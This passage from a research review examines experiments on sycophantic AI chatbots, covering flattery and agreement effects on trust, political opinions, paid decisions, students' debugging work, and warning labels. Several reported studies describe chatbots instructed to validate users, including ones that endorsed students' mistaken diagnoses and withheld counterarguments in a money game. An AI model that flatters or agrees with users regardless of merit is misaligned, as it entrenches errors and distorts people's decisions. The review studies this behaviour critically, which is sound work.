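| Obsequiousness | −.26 | −.34 |
| Excitement | .24 | .25 |

Agreement looks irrelevant to trust here. But chatbots that seemed more agreeable also seemed more obsequious, with correlations of .61 and .49, and obsequiousness went with distrust. To remove its influence, we can calculate the correlation between agreement (A) and trust (T) at a fixed level of obsequiousness (O):

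r(AT, given O) = (r(AT) − r(AO) × r(OT)) / √[(1 − r(AO)²) × (1 − r(OT)²)].

The published figures give about .19 in Study 2 and .23 in Study 3, so among chatbots that seemed equally obsequious, readers trusted the more agreeable ones somewhat more. This fits the idea that people welcome agreement when it comes without fawning. However, the participants were onlookers, and the obsequiousness items already include a judgment about motive. Someone who distrusts a chatbot for any reason may call a compliment "excessive" when another reader would not.

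### Other ways of separating tone from agreement

In Cheng and colleagues' imagined dilemmas, a friendly style had no reliable effect on people's verdicts, but agreement raised trust less when the style was friendly. The complimentary tone in the self-driving car chats also weakened the effect of agreement on trust. The friendly style resembled a close friend and the complimentary tone a generous teacher, but the interaction between tone and agreement is more believable because it ran in the same direction in both experiments.

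Agreement can have an effect without any change of tone. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people felt better supported by the agreeing assistant than by the neutral one, although both had the same instructions on tone and conversational style. But *Effects of AI Companions’ Sycophancy and Emotional Mimicry on Consumers’ Continuance Intention*, which varied agreeable words and nonverbal mimicry of the user's emotions separately among 636 Chinese respondents, found that less sycophantic companions provided better social support. The studies were done in different countries with different types of product, so it's hard to say why their results differ.

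Agreeing with users also doesn't seem to earn more trust than giving them a balanced view. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that reinforced participants' opinions, opposed them or presented a balanced view. Average trust was 5.17 for the reinforcing chatbot, 5.49 for the balanced one and 4.56 for the opposing one. Only the opposing chatbot scored reliably lower than the others. The study had 83 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the reinforcing and balanced chatbots. The opposing chatbot's lower score resembles the penalty for disagreement in Naveed and Fain's experiment.

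Users rated Naveed and Fain's soft-sycophantic persona, which agreed first and then raised concerns, about as highly as the hard-sycophantic one. A considerate opening may therefore earn most of the approval that complete agreement would, which could help explain why balance does so well.

Researchers can vary tone and content separately in a model's instructions, but users may not perceive them separately. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied a model's warmth and competence independently, each at three levels. Raising competence from the lowest level to the middle one made the model seem 1.1 points warmer, even at the same warmth setting. People may find a useful answer considerate. A two-by-two experiment on praise therefore needs a check that the complimentary version doesn't also seem more or less competent.

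### When praise backfires

Too much praise may lower people's trust in an AI assistant. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, about 1,000 people rated replies that ranged from critical to effusive. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly affirming replies and lower for critical or strongly approving ones. The drop for strongly approving replies was clearest in conflicts at work. Perceived warmth also mostly peaked at mild affirmation, except in personal relationship conflicts, where it rose again for the most effusive replies. But the replies that praised more also took the user's side more, so the study can't show whether praise or agreement caused the decline.

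Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, judge whether praise is excessive by comparing it with the quality of a contribution and the ability expected of the person who made it. A compliment on a simple budget might suit someone drawing up her first one but sound absurd to an accountant. The researchers found excessive praise far more often in social and interpretive subjects than in objective reasoning. Users are therefore most likely to receive it on subjects where it is hardest for them to check whether they deserve it.

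Even moderate compliments could lose their effect if they follow every message, because users can't tell from them which messages were good. The students in the Japanese trivia experiment who received constant praise for simple answers may well have taken it for sarcasm. The experimental evidence over longer periods is about agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week study in which participants talked to their assigned assistant every other day. Those with the agreeing assistant felt increasingly understood, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. The effect of agreement evidently doesn't wear off within three weeks, but the effect of compliments might. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that regular users can tire of them.

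An assistant's change of position makes its compliments suspicious only if the user can see the change. In the self-driving car experiment, the assistants first gave a neutral overview, so participants could see the adaptive versions move away from it. In everyday use, people often state their opinion in the first message, and an assistant that agrees at once has no earlier position to compare. Compliments may do less damage in those conversations than they did in the experiment.

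People may also discount praise from a seller, because the seller has an obvious motive to flatter them. The shoppers studied by Chai and colleagues saw no such motive in a robot, even when it looked humanlike. Drawing attention to the robot's thought processes made people see more of a motive and strengthened their preference for praise over flattery. A shopping assistant that explains its reasoning might therefore make customers more suspicious of its compliments.

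Friendliness without compliments can also lower customer satisfaction. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), participants imagined asking an AI representative for help, for example with an online order. In one version, the AI made small talk about the flu season before getting to the order. The paper attributes the lower satisfaction to violated expectations and awkwardness. Participants may have objected to the delay as much as to the friendliness.

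Neither this study nor the brand-agent experiment shows that flattery backfires because the agent has something to sell. Luxury and mass-market brands both want customers to buy, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of a sales motive. A direct test would give two groups the same compliments from the same agent and tell only one group that the agent earns a commission.

### Good arguments and pressure

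An assistant can change its position without being sycophantic. If the bakery owner mentions that she has already signed a wholesale customer, the chatbot should give a more optimistic answer about her savings. It should keep its answer the same if she only repeats that she is sure the money will last, because that adds no new information.

Researchers can tell sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement when a claim has a known answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) classifies agreement as sycophantic when a model repeats a user's wrong claim despite giving the correct answer to a neutral question, and as genuine when the user's claim is correct. For opinions, researchers could check whether the assistant would have shifted just as far toward a user who argued the opposite view equally well. If so, the arguments didn't cause the shift.

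The adaptive assistants in the self-driving car experiment were instructed to base their position on the user's stance, not the strength of the user's case, so they would have shifted whether the user's arguments were good or bad. Participants couldn't see this from a single conversation. The man who found the adjustment fine assumed that it followed from good arguments. Another man, who used the neutral, adaptive version, wrote that he thought the chatbot agreed because he was making good points, not because of its programming.

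In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun says that people often recognize excessive flattery, while quiet adaptation in a neutral tone is "much harder to detect". The authenticity scores are consistent with this, but they don't measure detection. At least one participant noticed the adaptation and approved of it. People may notice that a chatbot has changed its answer to match their view and credit their own arguments for the change.

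The experiment provides only weak evidence that this affects opinions. Among people who began with a positive or negative view, 73% kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral, adaptive assistant, compared with 57% after talking to the neutral, balanced one. Sun and Wang report no significance test for this difference, and the average strengthening was slightly larger with the balanced assistant.

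An experiment could test whether users can tell when an assistant has been persuaded and when it has just given in. Some participants would give the assistant a strong new reason to change its position, and others would only insist that it change. The assistant would change its position for half of each group and keep it for the other half. If participants trusted the changes equally in both groups, they would be rewarding the assistant for giving way, whether or not they had given it a reason.

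## Effects on opinions, decisions and task performance

Flattery and agreement matter more if they change what people think or do, not just how they rate a chatbot. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, the chatbot's persona did not reliably affect how often people changed their opinions or how much their emails improved, but each persona had only about 50 users. Two larger projects have measured political opinions and paid decisions, and a small study followed students step by step as they worked with a chatbot that agreed with their mistakes.

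### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 people in the United States had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a version instructed to validate their view, one with a version instructed to question it, and one with the default model. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation.

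Unlike Cheng and colleagues' experiments on apology and repair, this experiment measured people's views both before and after the conversation and included a group that talked about a different topic.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that an agreeing chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while a disagreeing one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. On a scale from 0 to 100, a supporter and an opponent of gun control who each became 2.68 points more extreme would be just over 5 points further apart.

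If both extremity figures are relative to the control group, agreement accounts for slightly more than half of the difference between the two chatbots. But in Naveed and Fain's ratings, nearly the whole gap came from lower ratings for disagreement. Agreement can therefore influence people's opinions even if extra agreement doesn't make them like the chatbot more.

The unmodified GPT-4o did not make people's political opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. With about 270 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the increase they did find came from a chatbot instructed to validate people, so it doesn't show that ordinary chatbots make opinions more extreme.

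In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with GPT-5. Across the experiments, Rathje and colleagues report that agreement generally made opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreement had the opposite effect. The work is a preprint, so the figures may change.

The agreeing chatbots also strengthened people's common tendency to rate themselves above average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. The effect on empathy is a little surprising because the conversations were about politics. Perhaps people took agreement on a difficult subject as a sign of their good judgment. They may also have been in a better mood, which could explain the higher self-ratings in the 1997 flattery experiment too.

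Participants thought the agreeing chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. This is understandable, because someone who thinks the facts support gun control will consider a chatbot accurate if it presents those facts and think it has an agenda if it keeps raising objections. People may therefore be least suspicious of slanted information when it favors their own view.

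### One-sided facts or validation

A chatbot that agrees with a user about gun control usually tells her that her view is reasonable and gives her statistics that support it. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the two by using agreeing and disagreeing chatbots, each with and without facts. Participants used versions of GPT-5, Claude or Gemini.

When the chatbots provided facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to the disagreeing one. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots provided no facts. Enjoyment depended on validation rather than facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts make opinions more extreme and certain, while validation makes the conversation pleasant.

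The evidence for this division is good but incomplete. As with the two halves of Carro's sample, finding an effect in one comparison but not in the other doesn't show that the effects differ. If the control group and the four chatbot groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 240 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations, but validation could have a smaller effect. The comparison between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots also doesn't show how much of the difference came from facts that supported users and how much from facts that challenged them.

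If the conclusion is right, removing compliments from a chatbot would make it less enjoyable without making its users' opinions more moderate. Checking its claims might not help either, because its statistics can all be correct and still be one-sided. A bakery owner, for example, could hear five true facts about successful bakeries without learning how many bakeries close in their first year.

### Decisions with money at stake

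Unlike opinions about gun control, most of the choices studied in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) affected what participants earned. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults and took 30 decision problems from an earlier economics study, which kept them from picking problems where sycophancy was likely to matter. Participants shared money with strangers, estimated a tax bill, split savings between an account and a stock fund, or decided how many tedious counting jobs to take on. Each person faced ten of the problems.

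After reading a problem, participants said which of two directions they were leaning in, such as sending a stranger a small or substantial amount of money. In some problems they then made their final choice immediately, and in the others they first talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes. The default version of the chatbot had a prompt designed to imitate consumer products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had the same prompt plus an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Both versions ran on GPT-4o in about half of the conversations and on GPT-5.2 in the rest.

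To measure agreement, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that favored one choice or the other, such as pay as a reason to do more counting jobs and boredom as a reason to do fewer. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, marked which considerations the chatbot had raised in each of about 10,000 conversations. It also rated, from 1 to 9, how much the chatbot had agreed with the participant and how flattering it had been. Human assistants rated a random sample, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's.

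The default chatbot was sycophantic by all three measures. It raised more considerations for the participant's leaning than against it. In each of the 30 tasks, it also, on average, agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticized.

Conlon and Schwardmann then measured how far apart people's choices were:

gap = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down.

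Choices were expressed in standard deviations so that those made in dollars, percentages and hours could be combined. If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already favor, the gap should be larger after a conversation than without one.

| | No chatbot | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations that support the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
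| Change among people leaning up | – | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change among people leaning down | – | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between the groups | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The default chatbot moved both groups toward each other and closed about a fifth of the gap (0.22 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.29). The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged. Its interval runs from a reduction of 0.10 to an increase of 0.04, so it is unlikely to have pushed the groups much further apart.

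Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% of them predicted, contrary to this result, that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices further apart.

Greater sycophancy did widen the gap, though, by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the default chatbot. Neither chatbot left people further apart than having no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann would have missed this if they had compared only the two chatbots, and would have concluded that sycophancy polarizes decisions.

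The default chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten of these reductions were significant at the 10% level. Only one task, a question about how much participants would pay for coffee, showed an increase at that level. Chance alone would produce one or two such increases among 30 tasks, so the coffee result may not reflect a real effect.

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. Three tasks allowed only two answers. In these tasks, random changes of mind can bring the groups closer together, because someone who has chosen one answer can only switch to the other. When the researchers instead used participants' certainty about which option was best, the average reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations.

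Participants without a chatbot didn't spend three minutes discussing the problem, and this difference may also have affected the results. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that extra thinking can't explain the result, because the content of the conversations predicted how much choices moved, and tasks with longer deliberation showed no greater effect. But explaining a choice to anyone, even an agreeable chatbot, may lead people to reconsider it. With the more sycophantic chatbot, reflection could have moderated choices while agreement polarized them, leaving a net effect near zero. A control group that spent three minutes writing down its reasons would help to separate the two effects.

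Talking to the default chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. People became more certain that they had chosen well, both in these tasks and in those that depended on personal preferences. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further but reduced errors by less, so a rise in certainty is a poor sign that the advice was good. The difference in errors, however, was not always statistically significant.

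Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the default one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. With about 10,000 conversations, the experiment could have detected even a small advantage for the sycophantic chatbot, which Naveed and Fain's could not. This strengthens the case that users' approval levels off once a chatbot is about as agreeable as ordinary ones.

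### From a leaning to a choice

In one task, three strangers each had $3 and secretly decided how much to put into a shared fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.2 and divided it equally. Each dollar a participant put in returned only 40 cents to her, so she earned the most by contributing nothing. But if all three contributed everything, each would finish with $3.60 instead of $3.

Conlon and Schwardmann publish two conversations with participants who leaned toward contributing little. One talked to the default chatbot, which first replied that holding back was tempting, but that everyone would end up with less if everyone thought that way. The participant answered that they would normally give at least half, but weren't sure the return was worth the risk. The chatbot suggested contributing 40–50%, explained the 40-cent return and worked out the payoffs for two examples. When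 the participant asked what it would do, it said that contributing nothing paid best, but that it would probably contribute a moderate amount. The participant contributed $1.61.

The other participant talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which began by saying that the participant's leaning made sense as a way to reduce risk. When the participant mentioned having found people ungenerous in the past, the chatbot called this experience a valuable guide and recommended trusting it. It never mentioned what the group could gain, and the participant contributed nothing.

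The first conversation scored 6 out of 9 for agreement and 5 for flattery, with three considerations counted on each side. The second scored 8 and 7, with two considerations counted for the participant's leaning and none against. The default chatbot gave its user reasons to reconsider, while the more sycophantic one gave only reasons to feel comfortable. These conversations are only illustrations, since the two people may have made different choices anyway. The one who contributed nothing also made the more profitable choice.

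### Debugging with an agreeing chatbot

*Invisible Saboteurs* examined what happens when a chatbot agrees with users who are wrong, whereas neither choice in the shared-fund game was a mistake. The 24 students each worked on two small machine-learning programs, one that predicted people's income level and one that predicted wine quality. Bo and colleagues had planted four errors in each program.

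Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. Before they answered, a separate model with access to the solutions gave them notes on any misconception in the student's message. The agreeing chatbot was instructed to go along with the student's beliefs. The other was not, and it usually corrected misconceptions. For example, the income program was overfitting, meaning it had learned its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. If a student thought it had the opposite problem and asked how to make it fit more closely, the agreeing chatbot would tend to help, which could make the program worse.

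The chatbots differed mainly when students were wrong. On 80 questions that contained misconceptions, a judge model rated the agreeing chatbot more validating 90% of the time and the correcting one more accurate 68% of the time. On 80 open questions without misconceptions, its ratings showed no reliable difference in validation or accuracy.

Students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each program. Bo and colleagues scored the result with F1, a measure that is high only if a program finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms. They calculated how much of the possible improvement each student achieved:

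relative improvement = (student's F1 − original F1) ÷ (best F1 − original F1).

Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. Scores with the agreeing chatbot varied so widely around that low average that some students must have made the program worse.

Bo and colleagues also recorded what students did with the advice. Students asked questions based on misconceptions, and relied on the answers, about equally often with both chatbots. But they followed unhelpful advice for 47% of their work with the agreeing chatbot, compared with 3% with the correcting one. One student, who later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", began with a mistaken question, received code unrelated to the real problem and spent several exchanges trying to make it run.

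The gap between 47% and 3% is partly due to how Bo and colleagues defined over-reliance. They counted work as over-reliance only if the chatbot had confirmed a mistaken idea, which the correcting chatbot seldom did. The improvement scores don't have this problem, so they are the stronger evidence.

To test whether misconceptions persisted, the researchers had students rate 12 statements about each program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after using the chatbot. Students' wrong beliefs moved toward the truth after they used the correcting chatbot, but didn't move reliably in either direction after they used the agreeing one. The number of correct beliefs did not differ reliably between the chatbots, so correction mostly changed how sure students were.

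Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but their results fit better with the agreeing chatbot having left misconceptions as they were. Nobody worked without a chatbot, so the study can't show whether the agreeing one did harm or just failed to help. The correcting chatbot was also better informed than most real assistants, because it received notes from a model that had seen the solutions. So the difference of 44 percentage points is probably larger than the difference between an agreeable chatbot and an ordinary one that has to find the errors itself.

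Correction didn't always work. The correcting chatbot correctly told one student that the income program was overfitting, but the student thought this unlikely because the program used only six features, or types of information about each person. The student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because of it.

Half of the students noticed no difference between the chatbots. Five others noticed one but attributed it to things like formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. One student said they had been too absorbed in the problem to notice anything. Perhaps people are more likely to notice agreement when they have little else to think about, as in Carro's short factual quiz, than when they are busy with difficult work.

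### Why the effects differ

Agreement made political opinions more extreme and left students stuck, but the default chatbot in the decision experiment moved people away from their leanings. These results are compatible because some chatbots were more one-sided than others and the users had different prior knowledge.

A chatbot can agree with a user only if it can tell what the user thinks. In pilot sessions for *Invisible Saboteurs*, people who asked only what was wrong with the code revealed little of what they believed, and the two chatbots behaved much the same. Bo and colleagues therefore had students write their own ideas about the errors first. In the decision experiment, the suggested opening message stated the participant's leaning, and about 86% of participants sent it unchanged. People who ask open questions in everyday life probably get less agreement than participants in either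 study.

How long people have held a view may also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had formed their leanings a minute earlier, on problems that most of them had never considered. Views on abortion are older and often part of how people see themselves, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could be more polarizing on subjects like that. But established views might be harder to change, since people seemed less influenced when they discussed their own quarrels than when they imagined someone else's.

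Chatbots probably influence users most through what they add to the users' own reasoning. In the decision experiment, the share of supporting considerations best predicted the change in choices, followed by ratings of agreement and then flattery. This fits the political experiments, in which facts changed opinions and validation made conversations enjoyable.

A mostly supportive chatbot can still moderate someone's view. Suppose there are five reasons to open a bakery and five reasons not to. The owner wants to open it, so she has already thought of four of the reasons for and only one of the reasons against. She hasn't told the chatbot which ones, and it gives her five reasons, most of them for opening. On average, one in five of its reasons for opening will be new to her, compared with four in five of its reasons against.

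| Reasons the chatbot gives | New reasons for | New reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 2 against | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 for, 1 against | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 for, none against | 1.0 | 0 |

Most of the new reasons she gets from a chatbot that is 60% supportive count against her plan, because she already knew most of the supporting ones. At 80%, the new reasons for and against balance, and the chatbot pushes her further toward opening only above that level. These percentages are close to those in the decision experiment, where the default chatbot (62% supportive) moderated choices and the more sycophantic one (77%) had almost no effect. A chatbot that gives only supporting facts would make her more confident and her view more extreme, while one that only praises the plan would give her no new reasons for or against it.

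Conlon and Schwardmann propose a similar explanation, that people are more likely to have overlooked reasons against their leaning than reasons for it. They didn't measure which reasons participants had already considered, so this remains a hypothesis. The example assumes that people give every new reason equal weight, but many people are quicker to accept a reason that suits them. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that users may discount support from a chatbot they expect to be supportive.

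Accurate evidence can fail to help people when it only confirms their guesses. In Batista and Griffiths' number task, the examples that fitted people's guesses also followed the rule, but far fewer people found the rule with them than with random examples. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the agreeing assistant may have had a similar effect when it left out the other person's side of the quarrel, which users were least likely to have considered.

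Having a correct answer to a task does not reliably limit the harm from bad advice. The decision experiment found no significant difference between tasks with a correct answer and those without one. Participants didn't learn the correct answer before they chose, so it couldn't warn them that the advice was bad.

The students could check their program against several measures of performance, but they had to know which one to look at. In the income program, low earners outnumbered high earners by about ten to one, so a version that classified everyone as a low earner would be right about 91% of the time but identify no high earners. Even a student who looked at the right measure would learn only that the program still had a problem, not that the chatbot had agreed with the wrong diagnosis.

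Experience with chatbots may make people less susceptible to their agreement. In the decision experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to the default chatbot than people who used it less (p = 0.02). Among the students, the agreeing chatbot put frequent users of language models at much less of a disadvantage on the belief quiz than other users, but this result is fragile because the sample was so small. Neither study assigned experience at random, and frequent users may differ in other ways, such as how much they know about the subject.

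## Whether knowing about flattery reduces its effect

Frequent chatbot users may be harder to influence because they have learned that chatbots tend to agree with them. If so, a company or a government could try telling everyone else about this tendency. Recent legislative proposals in the United States include labels on chatbots, mostly to remind users that they are talking to an AI.

### Four things a user may know

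Suppose an assistant calls the bakery plan excellent. The owner may know that a machine wrote the compliment. She may know that the praise is noncontingent, meaning that even a hopeless plan would have received it. She may know only that this assistant tends to agree with people, in which case it may still be agreeing this time because the plan is good. Or she may recognize this particular reply as flattery, perhaps because it is overblown or plainly meant to get something from her.

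| What the user knows | What she should do with the compliment | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| A machine wrote it | Unclear, since machines can be right | Cheng and colleagues, study 2b |
| The praise is noncontingent | Ignore it | Fogg and Nass |
| This assistant tends to agree | Discount it, but by an unknown amount | *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* |
| This reply is flattery | Ignore it and consider the motive | Chan and Sengupta |

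Each experiment mainly tests one of these kinds of knowledge, so a label's failure to help with one kind is little evidence about the others. For noncontingent praise, the main evidence is still the 1997 guessing game, in which flattery improved people's mood even though they knew it did not depend on their performance.

### Knowing that a machine wrote the reply

In study 2b, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the imagined dilemmas from study 2a, with the same neutral-style replies that either sided with the poster or disapproved. They told some participants that another person had written the reply and others that an AI had. An AI had written all the replies, so only the label differed.

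| Difference in scale points (95% interval) | Agreeing instead of disapproving | "Human" label instead of "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated rightness | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | not significant |
| Repair intention | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | not significant |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.99) |
| Performance trust | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.56 (0.22 to 0.90) |
| Moral trust | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +1.09 (0.71 to 1.47) |
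| Intention to return | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.67 (0.26 to 1.08) |

People thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, and the gap was widest for moral trust. But the label had no detectable effect on how right they judged the behavior to be or how much they wanted to make amends, and it didn't detectably change how agreement affected either rating.

This doesn't prove that agreement from a person and agreement from an AI have equal effects. An experiment measures the difference between two effects less precisely than it measures either effect. Judging from the published intervals, the uncertainty in that difference would be nearly half a point in each direction. Even if the estimated difference were zero, the AI label could have reduced the effect on rightness by about 30%, or the effect on repair by more than 40%, though it is very unlikely to have removed either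 effect.

Cheng and colleagues found that agreement had a stronger effect on how right people felt, and on their willingness to repair the conflict, among those who thought the adviser more objective. The researchers didn't randomly assign perceived objectivity, though, and people who had just accepted the adviser's judgment may have called the adviser objective for that reason. If perceived objectivity does strengthen the effect, warnings should perhaps address it, especially as people in the political experiments considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased.

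An AI label could also make people trust the adviser less but think that a machine has no stake in the quarrel, and these effects could roughly cancel out.

### Warning labels on an agreeing chatbot

Several of the same researchers then tested whether it helps to tell people that a chatbot tends to agree. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, they recruited 2,800 people and analyzed 2,610. Participants discussed a real conflict with the agreeing assistant from study 3. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner that stayed above the chat throughout:

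- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The agreement warning identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The harm warning repeated the agreement warning and added that such behavior has been shown to damage people's relationships and well-being.

| Difference from no label, in standard deviations | Basic label | Agreement warning | Harm warning |
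|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Intention to return | not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Quality of the replies | not significant | not significant | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | not significant | not significant | not significant |
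| Self-rated rightness (95% interval) | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Repair intention (95% interval) | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The basic label probably told participants nothing new, so its lack of effect is unsurprising. The two warnings made people think somewhat less of the chatbot, but did not reliably make them less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to make amends.

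The results are less clear-cut than the paper's title. The harm warning changed perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and self-rated rightness by 0.09, but only one of these similar-sized changes is statistically significant. Some of the p-values also look odd. With about 650 people per group, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations should have a p-value close to 0.05, yet the paper reports values of about 0.01 for three such results with the harm warning.

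The researchers had also set a stricter test, under which they would conclude that a label had no meaningful effect only if the interval excluded improvements of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Neither warning passed this test for rightness, and only the harm warning passed it for repair. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

Study 3 gives a rough idea of how much of the effect of agreement the warning labels could undo. In that study, the agreeing assistant scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on trust than the disapproving one, and its users scored about 0.6 higher on rightness. The labels lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18, at least a third of the trust difference, and rightness by less than 0.1, about a seventh of the rightness difference. This supports the researchers' view that warnings affect opinions of the chatbot more than its influence. The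 comparison is rough because everyone in the label experiment talked to an agreeing assistant, so the experiment didn't measure how much influence there was to remove.

The researchers suggest two reasons why people might distrust the chatbot more after a warning and still accept its verdict. First, the warnings didn't change how understood and validated people felt, and the influence may come from that feeling. Second, people may show the third-person effect, in which they accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The label makes this easy by warning only that the chatbot "may" agree with people who are wrong. A woman who is sure she was right to leave her sister out of a party can read it and conclude that it is meant for other people.

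Another possible explanation is that she discounts the chatbot's opinion but still finds its arguments convincing, such as that small parties are reasonable and that nobody can invite everyone. She also doesn't learn from the warning how her sister felt, and the agreeing assistant in study 3 seldom mentioned the other person's feelings.

### Recognizing a compliment as flattery

*Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (Chan and Sengupta, 2010) gives an older explanation of how flattery could still work on people who suspect it. The paper distinguishes an explicit attitude, which people form deliberately and can report, from an implicit attitude, which arises automatically and outside awareness. A compliment first produces a favorable reaction. When people notice the flatterer's motive, they correct their explicit attitude, but the favorable implicit attitude remains. *Even Phony Flattery Helps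 Close Deals*, a summary from the American Marketing Association, adds that the implicit attitude has more influence on what people do.

Participants in the experiments read a department store leaflet that praised their fashion sense. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, they overwhelmingly recognized it as flattery intended to sell clothes. HKUST (2010), an account from the researchers' university, describes how Chan and Sengupta measured participants' immediate and considered attitudes. They gave some participants only five seconds per question, which left little time for correction, and let others take as long as they liked. The hurried group rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity much more favorably than the others did.

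In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store that hadn't flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. Chan and Sengupta argue that the correction had become harder to recall by then, so the implicit attitude guided the choice.

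The flattering store also kept its advantage on the implicit measure after participants read about its high prices and limited range, although their explicit attitudes toward it became less favorable.

These results show that people's considered opinion immediately after flattery can be a poor predictor of their later choices. The results are weaker evidence that people held two separate attitudes, because even a hurried questionnaire answer is conscious, and people may have forgotten after three days why they had distrusted the store. The samples may also have been small, since HKUST reports that one of the studies had 55 students.

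Chan and Sengupta weakened the effect by having people write about one of their good qualities before reading the leaflet. These people had less favorable implicit attitudes to the store than people who hadn't done so. According to Scientific American, writing about something they wanted to change in themselves had the opposite effect. Both results fit self-enhancement theory and suggest that people who already feel good about themselves are harder to flatter.

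But this exercise might be hard to offer openly to chatbot users. *Affirmed Yet Unaware* (Sherman, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2009) found that such exercises had weaker effects when people learned that the exercises were meant to boost self-esteem. Awareness may therefore weaken the remedy more reliably than it weakens flattery.

### What dual attitudes predict for chatbots

If Chan and Sengupta are right, a warning label should lower people's considered ratings of a chatbot but have less effect on their immediate reaction to it. The label's effect on their choices should also fade over the following days. A user might say after a labeled conversation that she is less likely to come back, then come back as often as anyone else.

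The chatbot experiments test only the first prediction. The warnings lowered considered ratings, but any theory in which people believe warning labels would predict that. Participants answered immediately after the conversation, with no reported time limit, and nobody checked whether they used the assistant again.

The rightness ratings aren't a clear test of the theory either. Chan and Sengupta measured attitudes to the flatterer, whereas self-rated rightness is a considered opinion about oneself. If people can correct their considered opinion of a store, they could in principle correct their considered opinion of themselves too, and the theory doesn't explain why they wouldn't. To test the theory on chatbots, researchers could repeat the label experiment, limit half of each group to five seconds per question, and three days later offer everyone a choice between the agreeing assistant and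 another one.

Outside the laboratory, some people who recognize flattery from a chatbot don't mind it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzes discussions among ChatGPT users. Users expressed serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions, for example that it might reinforce bad decisions, and were positive about it in about 10%. Some compared it to established psychotherapy techniques. Only 1.3% of the discussions described a loss of trust, including by people who had realized that their confidence in their own work came from flattery. The figures cover only people who chose to post, so they can't show how common each reaction is. They do show that a label identifying flattery could tell some people about something they already recognize and like.

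### A warning that reduced persuasion

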